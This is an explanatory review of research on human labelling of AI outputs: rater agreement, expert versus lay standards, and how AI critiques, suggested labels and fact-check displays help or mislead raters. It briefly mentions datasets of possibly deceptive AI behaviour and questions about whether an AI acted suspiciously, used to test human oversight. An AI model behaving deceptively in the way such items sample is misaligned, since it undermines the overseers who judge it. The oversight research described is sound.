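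The specialists showed no visibly higher agreement than the doctoral students, who were attentive and had some political science training. Crowd workers did much worse than both groups on the easy texts, where careful reading was presumably enough to find the right answer. Much of the apparent expert advantage may therefore come from attention. The sample had only 20 texts of each kind, and the researchers deliberately chose them from the extremes.

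Clearer instructions helped in another task from the same project. After the researchers rewrote the labelling rules for one study, their own agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. They had labelled the texts before and wrote the new rules themselves, so other raters might gain less. A rule can also raise agreement without improving anyone's understanding of the text. If the instructions exclude passing mentions, for example, raters will stop disagreeing about whether to count them.

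Clinicians judging AI outputs show the same dependence on the question:

- In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two physicians read simulated emergency consultations and judged whether the chatbot had given in to the patient. They agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.936.
- In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether AI answers were correct. Pairs of them agreed 84% of the time, a kappa of 0.61. They agreed far less about how difficult the questions were, with an alpha of 0.21.
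- In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians scored AI responses against set criteria. Their agreement was 77% on one group of cases and 88% on another.

Experts can agree on most items but still disagree about the ones that matter most. For *VeriFact* (2025), three clinicians checked whether patients' records supported statements in written summaries. On statements written by a language model, they agreed 85% to 89% of the time. But on statements from human and AI summaries that at least one clinician had marked as unsupported or not addressed by the records, they agreed only 31% to 51% of the time. Some drop is inevitable, because those verdicts were rare and this group includes every statement that only one clinician marked that way. Still, a developer who hires clinicians to find unsupported claims should expect them to disagree about many of the claims they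 flag.

Experts may also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts from language research and the IT industry who scored AI-generated business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same. The rest moved by one point (37.5% up and 25% down), so the experts hadn't reversed their opinions. These percentages are all exact eighths, so the sample may have been as small as eight scores.

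Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down their criteria, then used these to adjust a small language model to imitate each expert's scoring. Adding the criteria to a version that had only the expert's professional background made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine experts. The experts may not know exactly how they judge, or their criteria may have changed since they did the original scoring. The model may also have been poor at applying written criteria. If the written criteria don't match how the experts scored, giving them to lay raters as instructions won't be enough to make those raters score like experts.

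### When the task changes too

Researchers who hire experts often also give them a different task, as Freitag and colleagues did with error marking. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, measured how much the task alone can change the labels. They had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers. The students scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 and, in another task, saw both answers and chose the better one or neither.

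The two tasks gave correlated but not identical labels. Dsouza and Kovatchev turned each student's separate scores into preferences, which matched that student's direct choices 60% of the time. That is about as often as two different students made the same direct choice on a pair (59%).

Some of this inconsistency would have appeared even if the task had not changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated a comparison gave the same label only 68% of the time. The students did not repeat either task in the same form, so their own consistency on a repeated task is unknown. In most of the mismatches, one label was a tie. Students reversed their preference between the two tasks in only 12% of cases.

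Few pairs were hard in both tasks. Dsouza and Kovatchev also replaced the students with language models, which disagreed with each other on almost entirely different pairs than the students had. That conflicts with Nakamura and colleagues' results, in which models disagreed on the same texts that divided people. Dsouza and Kovatchev used models with eight billion parameters or fewer and told the students to judge "quality" however they understood it. Nakamura and colleagues used mostly stronger models and gave everyone the same written rules. Disagreement seems to be a better guide to hard items when the raters are capable and answering the same question.

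Researchers who compare lay people with experts may attribute a change in labels to the new raters when it came from the new task. Dsouza and Kovatchev's result is a reason to check for this, although they did not compare the two groups.

### Corrections and choices of standard

Expertise corrects a label when the expert can point to a defect that the lay rater would also count against the output, such as a mistranslated word or a false statement in a confident tone. The expert's label is then a reasonable estimate of the label the lay rater would give with enough time, information and expertise, because the lay rater wanted an accurate answer and just missed the error.

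When an expert and a lay rater notice the same feature but value it differently, a developer who hires the expert is choosing whose standard to use. A publisher of literary fiction might reasonably train a model on expert writers' labels, while a company that makes bedtime stories for general readers has good reason to use those readers' labels. For emotional support, a developer may decide that clinicians should set the standard because endorsing a distressed person's worst suspicions could harm them. That safety judgment would need evidence that the endorsement does harm, which Chi and colleagues did not measure.

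A developer who doesn't know which of these is happening could show lay raters what the expert found and let them label the item again. If most switch to the expert's label, they had missed something they care about. If they understand the point and keep their label, the expert was using a different standard, and more training for the lay raters may not make their labels match the expert's.

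## Giving raters AI critiques and suggested labels

Few projects can afford to have an expert review every item and point out what lay raters missed, but an AI assistant can comment on each one. It can give raters a critique, which points to a possible flaw and leaves the judgment to them, or a suggested label, which they accept or change.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) shows a critique of a short program. A user asked for a Python function that opens files only inside a folder called /safedir, and ChatGPT's answer checked whether the file's full path started with "/safedir". The critique, attached to that line of code, warned that someone could get round the check with a similarly named folder. For example, the path /safedir-private/notes.txt also starts with "/safedir", so the function would open a file it should refuse. A rater can confirm this in a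 minute without having to trust the AI system that wrote the critique.

A suggested label is harder to check when the text is ambiguous. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had people label remarks from community conversations about the pandemic. In one example from the labelling guide, the speaker "did not feel listened to by my doctor" and had no alternative. The guide puts this remark under "Reducing barriers", in a group of labels about community organizations, though the speaker doesn't mention one. A rater could also defend "Health Care Providers" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". The rater will find something in the remark to support whichever of the three labels an assistant suggests, and has no test that would rule it out.

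### Critiques of summaries

In an early experiment with critiques at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022) trained a language model to summarize one aspect of a passage and to criticize such summaries. They then asked labelers to write as many criticisms of a summary as they could, taking as long as they needed.

Half the labelers worked without AI help. The others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click. Each group judged three kinds of summary: those the model wrote, those people wrote honestly, and those in which a person had deliberately hidden a flaw.

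Labelers who saw AI critiques found about 50% more problems than labelers working alone. They criticized 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for labelers working alone, and rated them 4.9 out of 7 on average instead of 5.6.

A lower rating is better only if the criticisms are sound, and labelers edited just 15% of the critiques they adopted. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to check the results.

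| Misleading summaries | Labelers alone | Labelers with AI critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of criticisms judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The critiques helped labelers find real flaws. But labelers wrote more criticisms in total while the share that were valid barely changed, so the number of invalid criticisms must also have grown, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

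The researchers had begun with a task closer to ordinary preference labelling, in which people chose between two answers. They used the majority view of five unassisted people as the reference answer and tested whether critiques made one person more accurate. Critiques written by people improved accuracy significantly, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and could have been due to chance. The team dropped the task because it needed too much labelling to show an effect.

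### Critiques of code

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used RLHF to train a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to criticize code. Some of the programs contained subtle bugs that contractors had inserted into ChatGPT's answers, and others contained natural bugs that raters had caught in their normal work.

The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who labelled data for ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Some wrote a critique from scratch, while others edited CriticGPT's critique, deleting comments they rejected and occasionally adding their own. Contractors then compared critiques of the same program without knowing who or what had written them.

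The next table summarizes the results for natural bugs.

| Critique written by | Coverage of serious problems | False problems and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | No higher than CriticGPT alone | In between |

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those by unassisted people 63% of the time, and preferred critiques by a person working with CriticGPT to unassisted ones 60% of the time. The person therefore helped mainly by removing false claims. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors working alone did.

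McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors missed so many bugs mainly because people working alone made fewer comments. Lack of specialist knowledge came next, followed by the difficulty of the bugs. A developer might get some of the benefit of AI critiques by paying people for longer reviews, but the reviewers would still miss bugs in a Python library they had never used.

The researchers also tried CriticGPT on real training data, most of which wasn't code. They had it look for problems in answers that one rater had called "flawless". When it reported one, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree.

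The fourfold difference overstates how much the critiques helped the reviewers judge answers, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Suppose CriticGPT flagged 25 of every 100 answers, including all 6 that an unaided second rater would have marked down. That rater would mark down 24% of the flagged answers without reading any critiques. CriticGPT may have helped partly by choosing which answers to recheck, which is still useful to a developer who can't recheck everything.

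### Finding flaws and choosing the better answer

McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more problems leads to better labels, but they tested this directly only on hard programming problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution from a pair in which one had passed a set of tests and the other had failed, and they couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic model didn't significantly improve their choices. The researchers suspect the critic was at a disadvantage because they had sampled many solutions to find a correct one but only one critique of each.

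Critiques can also fail to help when raters can't separate the real bugs from the false ones. Suppose that one of two programs has a serious bug. The critic reports that bug 80% of the time, but it also invents a serious bug in each program 40% of the time. A rater who can check every claim and discard the false ones will choose correctly whenever the critic reports the real bug and guess otherwise:

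0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90

A rater who believes every claim will see at least one reported bug in the faulty program 88% of the time and in the sound one 40% of the time. This rater chooses correctly when only the faulty program has a reported bug, and tosses a coin when both or neither do:

0.88 × 0.6 + ½ × (0.88 × 0.4 + 0.12 × 0.6) = 0.74

If two raters would each have been right 80% of the time on their own, the same critic raises one rater's accuracy by 10 points and lowers the other's by 6. Raters who can run the code are more likely to benefit, but the contractors who judged the hard problems could not run it.

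Models have improved a lot since these experiments, so the old rates of bugs found and bugs invented don't apply to current critics. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) give some idea of the change in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They had language models rate critiques of arguments about ethics, politics, AI safety and similar subjects, then compared the models' rankings with an expert's. Random ratings had an error of 0.173, an early 2024 version of GPT-4 had an error of 0.152, and GPT-5 had an error of 0.080.

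A developer could use a model like this to remove weak critiques before raters see them, which would reduce the number of false problems they're shown. But the rankings cover arguments rather than code, and the comparison doesn't test whether raters choose better answers with the remaining critiques.

### Suggested labels

Even if critiques are easier to check, a bare verdict can be worth showing to raters because it can contain information that a critique leaves out. Saunders and colleagues compared two automatic ways of telling honest summaries from misleading ones. One used the model's direct estimate of whether a summary had a flaw, and the other used its score for the best critique it could write. The direct estimate was more accurate however many critiques the model tried. The model could apparently detect some flaws that it couldn't explain, although the result may also reflect critique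 scores that favoured trivial complaints.

Another reason is the hope of saving time. Schroeder and colleagues tested this with 410 crowd workers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. Most of the experiment used 200 remarks from the New York conversations. Five people labelled each remark, and they could apply several of the 20 available labels. A control group saw no suggestions. Three other groups each saw GPT-4's suggested labels in a different form: as a list under the remark, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or already highlighted among the options.

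People who saw suggestions took longer. The three assisted groups averaged 66 to 79 seconds per remark, compared with 54 for the control group. The extra time may be because they also had to rate the suggestions.

People who saw suggestions were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the task better, but they did no better or worse on questions that checked basic understanding. Those questions came from cases on which almost everyone had agreed in an earlier trial, so they could reveal serious confusion but not errors on subtle cases. The increase in confidence is therefore weak evidence that people became more accurate.

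Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen. The share that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the suggested labels were already highlighted.

The additional labels also changed how common different motives for getting vaccinated seemed. By majority vote, the control group found 4 remarks in which someone based a health decision on data, while the group that saw a plain list of suggestions found 19. This was the rarest of three personal motives in the control group's labels, but it tied for second in the other group's.

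GPT-4's suggestions may have been correct for some of those 15 extra remarks. Someone choosing from 20 labels can easily overlook one that applies, and a suggestion would remind them of it. Schroeder and colleagues used the unassisted crowd's labels as their standard, so their comparison shows how much the suggestions changed people's labels but not whether the changes made the labels more accurate. Community workers had written the labelling guide and labelled remarks from these conversations themselves, so comparing both sets of crowd labels with theirs would have helped to check accuracy.

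### Why a model scores well on labels it helped to produce

Developers also use human labels to test models, and the test becomes circular if the model being tested suggested those labels. Schroeder and colleagues measured this problem with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model applies labels the crowd didn't or misses labels the crowd did apply. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. When the researchers repeated the exercise with suggestions from Llama 3.1, Meta's openly available model, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Each model's own labels were the same in both comparisons.

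The arithmetic is simple. Let s be the share of a model's labels that people would have chosen anyway, and let a be the share of the remaining labels that they adopt after seeing them. If the suggestions never put people off a label that they would have chosen, the new agreement is

s + a(1 − s)

With s = 0.40, a rise to between 0.81 and 0.87 means the majority adopted between 68% and 78% of the labels it would otherwise have left out (a).

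Labels from raters who saw a model's suggestions can also make the less accurate model look better. Suppose raters choose between two answers for each of 100 texts, and without help they always choose the right one. Model X is right on 70 texts and model Y on 75, and their mistakes are unrelated. If raters see X's suggestions and adopt half of its 30 wrong answers, X will match 85 of their labels and Y about 68.

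The 100 labels now include 15 errors, all copied from Model X. Model X matches those 15 errors and the 70 labels it got right, so it scores 85%. Model Y matches 75% of the 85 correct labels and makes the same mistake on 25% of the 15 errors, so it scores 67.5%.

| | Score on unassisted labels | Score on labels made with X's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 70% | 85% |
| Model Y | 75% | 67.5% |

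Y is the more accurate model, but X wins by 17.5 points. A reward model trained on the second set of labels would learn X's mistakes as if people preferred them. Adding more raters wouldn't help if they all saw the same suggestions. To test X fairly, the developer needs labels from people who never saw its answers.

Critiques can cause a subtler version of this problem. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, the same model wrote many of the summaries and all of the critiques. If the model repeated a false claim in a summary because it couldn't recognize the claim as false, its critiques probably wouldn't mention it. A rater who saw eight critiques of other points might conclude that the rest of the summary was sound.

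### Reconsidering after a disagreement

An assistant can also wait until the rater has given a label and respond only if it disagrees. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared people's choices between chatbot answers with GPT-4's. The two agreed more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them its judgment and asked whether they would change their mind.

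This procedure saves effort because people review only a minority of their labels. It also shows whether GPT-4's explanation can persuade someone who started with the opposite view. But without reference answers, we can't tell whether the changed labels are better.

Suppose a rater and GPT-4 each judge 100 pairs. Both are right on 70 and both are wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 20, and each is right on half of those. If the rater reviews the 20 disagreements and switches to GPT-4's label on 10 of them, the rater could end up right on anywhere from 70 to 90 pairs, depending on how many of the switched labels were originally correct.

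| | Before review | Rater switches at random | Rater switches only where GPT-4 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels changed | – | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement with GPT-4 | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Rater's accuracy | 80% | 80% | 90% |

Without the last row, the results for a rater who switched at random and one who recognized every good argument would look identical. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know when GPT-4 was right. Even the perfect reviewer reaches only 90% accuracy, because raters don't review the 10 pairs that they and GPT-4 both got wrong.

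Reviewing only disagreements also makes ordinary inconsistency look like persuasion. With two options and no ties, a rater who disagrees with GPT-4 and then changes their mind must end up agreeing with it, whatever the reason for the change. The retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed that people change some choices without new information, and only a control group that reconsidered without seeing GPT-4's judgment could show how many. The answers may also overstate persuasion because people were reacting to a judgment that someone had just shown them, and saying that they would change a label takes no effort.

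Cooper and colleagues used a similar check on harder material. Their dataset contains 951 critiques of arguments, mostly on questions with no agreed answer. Experts scored each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as strength, clarity and correctness, and gave it an overall score. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, then revisited the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest AI raters.

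The researchers learned more from a random sample of 52 critiques in the dataset, because Cooper rechecked almost all of her ratings there, not just the disagreements. She had the AI ratings available as she rechecked, and her average distance from the expert group's final ratings fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She thought most of the improvement came from rechecking and little from the AI ratings.

That impression is plausible, but the study had no group that rechecked without AI ratings, so it can't separate the effect of the AI ratings from the effect of rechecking. The final ratings are also an imperfect standard, because they are an average that includes Cooper's own later ratings, and the experts settled on them after discussing the critiques for seven or eight hours. GPT-5's ratings were closer to the final ratings than to Cooper's first ones (0.169 against 0.206). This may be because the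 experts became more accurate, the averaging removed some noise, or the AI ratings influenced Cooper.

Even without a reference answer, a person can sometimes settle a disagreement by examining the reasons. One argument in the dataset claims to derive a moral duty from plain facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave this critique an overall score of 0.9, while three experts gave it 0, 0 and 0.05.

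According to the model's written explanation, the premise contains a hidden moral claim. But the premise only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes, and anyone can describe a belief without sharing it. The moral claim is in the second premise, since saying that all her beliefs are true endorses her beliefs about what people ought to do. A rater who reads the model's reasoning can find this mistake and keep the original rating with good reason. A rater shown only the score of 0.9 would know that a capable model disagreed but not why.

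A model's reasons help only with the items that someone reviews. Cooper's recheck of her largest disagreements with the AI raters would miss any critique that she and they had misread in the same way. To look for such errors, a developer can also have people recheck a random sample of the labels on which rater and model agreed. The developer could mix these with the disputed labels and ask for a fresh judgment before showing the model's reasons, so that reviewers can't tell which labels the model disputed.

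## When AI assistance corrects raters and when it misleads them

An assistant can make raters more accurate overall while making them worse at catching its mistakes. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 items correctly. Raters working alone get 72 of those 90 right, plus 6 of the 10 the model got wrong, for a total of 78. When they can see the model's answers, they get 81 of the 90 right but only 2 of the other 10, for a total of 83.

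Researchers separate these effects by measuring accuracy on each set of items. Let q₁ be the share of labels that raters get right on items the model got right, and q₀ the share they get right on items the model got wrong. In the example, q₁ rises from 80% to 90% while q₀ falls from 60% to 20%. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two:

overall accuracy = P(model right) × q₁ + P(model wrong) × q₀

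If a model is right 90% of the time, a one-point rise in q₁ offsets a nine-point fall in q₀, leaving raters' overall accuracy unchanged. Overall accuracy therefore becomes a worse measure of whether raters still catch the model's errors as the model improves.

Over-reliance means accepting an assistant's wrong answer when the rater would have been right without help, and it lowers q₀. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance for a single decision as changing a correct first answer to follow wrong advice. To count such cases, researchers need each person's answer from both before and after the advice.

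Most experiments on AI assistance for raters compare separate groups instead, so they can measure only the net change in q₀. An assistant that reaches the wrong verdict can still help some raters, perhaps by quoting a useful source that it misread. Those corrected labels offset some of the harm, so a fall in q₀ is a minimum estimate of how many labels the assistant changed from right to wrong.

### Nine ways to display a fact-check

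In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of an assistant's output help raters and which mislead them. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, asked crowd workers whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's chatbot Gemini was factually accurate. The reference answer was the majority view of three trained fact-checkers.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to check facts. To check a sentence, such as one calling strawberries a good source of vitamin C, it split the sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, explained what they showed and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that reached that verdict.

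The assistant's verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time. Jain and colleagues focused on these sentences because a developer could accept the assistant's verdicts on the rest and use raters only for the hard ones.

They divided the raters into ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group had no assistance. Eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and the last saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, as in a one-round debate. The table gives results on the 280 sentences for three of the groups.

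| What raters saw | All sentences | Assistant right (q₁) | Assistant wrong (q₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(A caption in the paper puts unassisted accuracy at 69.3%, but the appendix gives 67.3%, and only that figure fits the split between q₁ and q₀. The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.)

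Showing raters search results and quotations raised their accuracy by 6 points. They improved on sentences the assistant had judged correctly and did no worse on those it had misjudged. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy further on the sentences it had judged correctly but lowered it by about 16 points on the others, so most of the benefit disappeared.

The raters who saw verdicts weren't copying them blindly. Unassisted raters were wrong on 28.7% of labels where the assistant was right, and the verdicts removed about half of those errors. Where the assistant was wrong, the verdicts cost raters about a quarter of the labels they would have got right alone. Raters were therefore better at accepting good verdicts than at accepting bad ones, but the assistant was wrong so often on these sentences that the losses nearly cancelled the gains:

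0.605 × 14.7 − 0.395 × 16.5 = 8.9 − 6.5 = 2.4 points

Quoted evidence probably does less harm than a verdict from the assistant, because a rater has to read the evidence to reach a conclusion. Evidence can also be useful when the verdict is wrong, since the assistant may have found the right page but misunderstood it.

The assistant misled raters even though the display warned them in several places that it could. In a further test, the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy. On the sentences the assistant had got wrong, unassisted raters then scored 67.1%, up from 61.4% without the bonus, but raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unassisted raters.

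When raters saw two opposing outputs, overall accuracy was 64.9%, not significantly different from accuracy without assistance, and neither q₁ nor q₀ changed detectably. Raters may have ignored the display, which contained twice as much text as the next longest one. The researchers also hadn't trained the assistant to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

The harm from reasoning and verdicts is better established than the benefit of evidence. The fall in q₀ had a p-value below 0.001, while the overall gain from evidence had a p-value of 0.023. If no display had any effect, nine independent comparisons would still produce at least one p-value that low about 19% of the time. When raters worked for a bonus, the evidence group scored 72.4% and the unassisted group 68.9%, a gap that could be due to chance.

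One rater with evidence was right on 73.3% of the sentences, close to the 71.3% for a majority vote of about five unassisted raters on the same sentences in an earlier wave. The saving in labour is smaller than five to one, however, because every form of assistance made raters slower, and quoted evidence was among the slower displays.

### When the raters get better

Jain and colleagues later ran a new wave with the same pool of raters, who had by then practised on this task and on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Unassisted accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and was now 74.1% on the 280 hard sentences.

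The raters had the same assistant but less to gain from it. Evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and the full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

A rater who copied every verdict on these sentences would be right 60.5% of the time. If practised raters copied the verdict on a random 30% of sentences and used their own judgment on the rest, their accuracy would be

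0.3 × 60.5% + 0.7 × 74.1% = 70.0%

which matches the result. The raters may not have chosen at random, but the sum shows how little copying it takes to do harm when the rater is more accurate than the assistant.

The improvement may not be due to practice alone. The researchers didn't limit the comparison to people who took part both times, so weaker raters may have dropped out. Either way, an aid that helps one group of raters may not help a more skilled group, so a developer would need to test it again as the workforce changes.

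The later wave also complicates one of the paper's main results. Jain and colleagues combined the assistant's verdicts on sentences where it was confident with majority votes from people on the 280 hard ones. When the people had no assistance, accuracy on the full set was 89.3%, higher than the AI system's 87.7%. In a follow-up with evidence, accuracy reached 91.3%.

The follow-up was open to people who had taken part before, however, while the unassisted votes came from the first wave. In the later wave, where both groups had access to the same experience, the combined system scored 90.3% without evidence and 90.5% with it. Much of the two-point gain may therefore have come from practice. The benefit of dividing the work between people and the AI system is more secure, since it appeared in both waves. (The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which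 may flatter the result somewhat.)

### Two suggested answers

Showing raters more than one possible answer might make them less likely to accept the model's top answer. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this on a wider range of questions. Some required expert knowledge or a web search, some were about long texts, and others asked whether an AI system had behaved suspiciously.

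The model, GPT-5-mini, suggested its two most likely answers and briefly explained each. The researchers tested these suggestions on questions where the model had low confidence, and used 122 of the questions for the final results. Three people answered each question without help, and three others answered it with the suggestions.

| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
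|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |

Raters gained 17.4 points where the model's own answer was right (p = 0.006). Where it was wrong, they gained 5.3 points, but the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.2 to a gain of 12.7. With the suggestions, raters were about as accurate as the model alone, which scored 37.7%.

Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance, noting that when the model was wrong, raters still adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. But those raters were right in 22% of such cases, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. Unassisted raters were right on only 19.3% of the same questions, so most people who accepted a bad suggestion would probably have been wrong without it. By the definition based on q₀, the experiment found no over-reliance on average.

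On 15 of the 191 low-confidence questions, neither suggestion was right and most assisted raters were wrong, although most unassisted raters had been right. On 18 others, most assisted raters found the right answer despite two wrong suggestions. With so few people per question, a majority can change by chance, so these counts illustrate the two outcomes but don't measure how common they are.

How hard a suggested answer is to check may explain why AI assistance corrected raters on some questions and misled them on others. When the suggestion is about a long story, the rater knows what to look for, and one passage may be enough to confirm it. To check a suggested value for a long chain of nested true-or-false operations, the rater has to work through the whole chain, while accepting the suggestion takes a second.

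Xu and colleagues also had the model break questions into smaller ones, and people answered only those the model was uncertain about. This made no significant difference to q₁ or q₀. It failed completely on the questions about suspicious behaviour, because the smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation (in one case, all about gardening) rather than the AI system's behaviour.

### Similar accuracy, fewer corrections

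*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found the fall in q₀ that the much smaller study by Xu and colleagues did not. It collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items from eight datasets, including factual questions, reasoning puzzles, plans for household robots, pairs of chatbot replies and examples of possibly deceptive AI behaviour. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

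In the Top-N condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short rationale. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence so that raters couldn't simply pick the answer it ranked first.

Sonnet's own answers were right on 65.3% of items. On the items it got wrong, human accuracy was 36.7% without assistance and 20.6% with Top-N. On the items it got right, human accuracy was 7.3 points higher with Top-N. These figures imply that q₁ rose from 76.2% to 83.5%, so overall accuracy was

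without assistance: 0.653 × 76.2% + 0.347 × 36.7% = 62.5%

with Top-N: 0.653 × 83.5% + 0.347 × 20.6% = 61.7%

The suggestions had almost no effect on overall accuracy, but that figure alone can hide their effects on individual items. The next table divides all the items by who was right.

| | No assistance | Top-N |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8% | 54.5% |
| Only the model right | 15.5% | 10.8% |
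| Only the human answer right | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Both wrong | 22.0% | 27.6% |

The share of items on which people could correct the model fell from 12.7% to 7.1%, or from about 500 items to about 280. People and the model were also both wrong more often.

Suppose a developer sent every item on which only the rater or only the model was right to an expert who always found the correct answer. Final accuracy would be 78.0% with unassisted raters and 72.4% with assisted ones. Assistance would reduce the share of items sent to the expert from 28.2% to 17.9%, but more than half of that reduction would come from model errors that the raters no longer corrected.

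Without an expert, the developer has to guess which answer to trust. Shi and colleagues tested automatic rules for choosing between the two sources, using 260 combinations of datasets, human conditions and measures of confidence. Even with the best rule for each combination, the combined answers averaged 0.3 points less accurate than the better source alone. The extra corrections from unassisted raters are useful only if they can be identified, and selecting answers with these rules mostly failed to do that.

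With the second form of assistance, q₀ can fall even when overall accuracy rises. Gemini 3 Flash broke each item into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Overall human accuracy was 64.5%, two points higher than without assistance, but on items that Gemini got wrong by itself, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one dataset, the model filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so raters were mostly reviewing its work.

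Hiding the model's ranking may not have made raters choose independently. Shi and colleagues looked at cases where the candidate Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another candidate on the screen was right. Among raters who picked one of the candidates, only 11% chose the right one in a dataset of possibly deceptive answers, and 16% did so for pairs of chatbot replies. The written rationales may have revealed which candidate the model ranked first, or people may have found the wrong candidates plausible anyway.

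AI assistance can also make raters more likely to approve unsafe plans. When raters judged whether a robot should carry out a detailed household plan, they were right about 89.7% of the unsafe plans without assistance, 81.2% with Top-N and 84.9% with the smaller questions. Accuracy on safe plans rose, so assisted raters were more willing to approve plans in general.

### Large gains and large losses

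Average accuracy changed little, but the effect on individual datasets was large. Both forms of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a set of 120 questions about when the law or medical evidence calls for treating groups of people differently. Top-N lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on 300 factual questions that required a web search.

On the half of the legal and medical questions that the researchers held back for testing, people answered 37.9% correctly without assistance, while Sonnet answered 84.5% correctly. Raters who took Sonnet's suggestions seriously would therefore usually benefit.

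On the web-search questions, unassisted humans were right about 80% of the time, roughly as often as Sonnet with search. But the assistant that wrote the suggestions could not search, so raters saw plausible answers that it had not been able to check. They may also have searched less themselves, though nobody recorded this.

This mismatch affects how to read q₀. Shi and colleagues sorted items by whether the model was right when it answered alone, not by whether the advice on the screen was right. On two datasets, the model had web search when it answered alone but not when it assisted raters. The fall in q₀ still shows that people corrected fewer of the model's standalone errors, but it doesn't measure exactly how often they followed bad advice.

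People can also use an assistant's advice and still catch most of its mistakes. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met a series of requirements, using an assistant that was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every requirement. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They followed some wrong recommendations on items that unassisted reviewers had got right, but they gained more from adopting its correct recommendations than they lost from those errors. Advice on specific requirements may be easier to check than a single overall verdict, although the study did not compare the two.

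### How far the comparisons can be trusted

Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons are observational. They collected data for the conditions in separate online studies and have no record of assigning people at random. On the household plans, 11 people gave all the unassisted labels, while 21 worked with Top-N and 43 with the smaller questions, so a few unusually careful people in the unassisted group could have noticeably changed its results.

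Data processing also nearly created a false effect. One dataset required four true-or-false answers per item, and the software at first rejected answers in an unexpected format. It dropped 25.8% of the unassisted ratings but only 0.08% of those from the group given smaller questions, whose screen enforced the expected format. Until the researchers fixed this, the imbalance accounted for most of that group's apparent advantage on the dataset.

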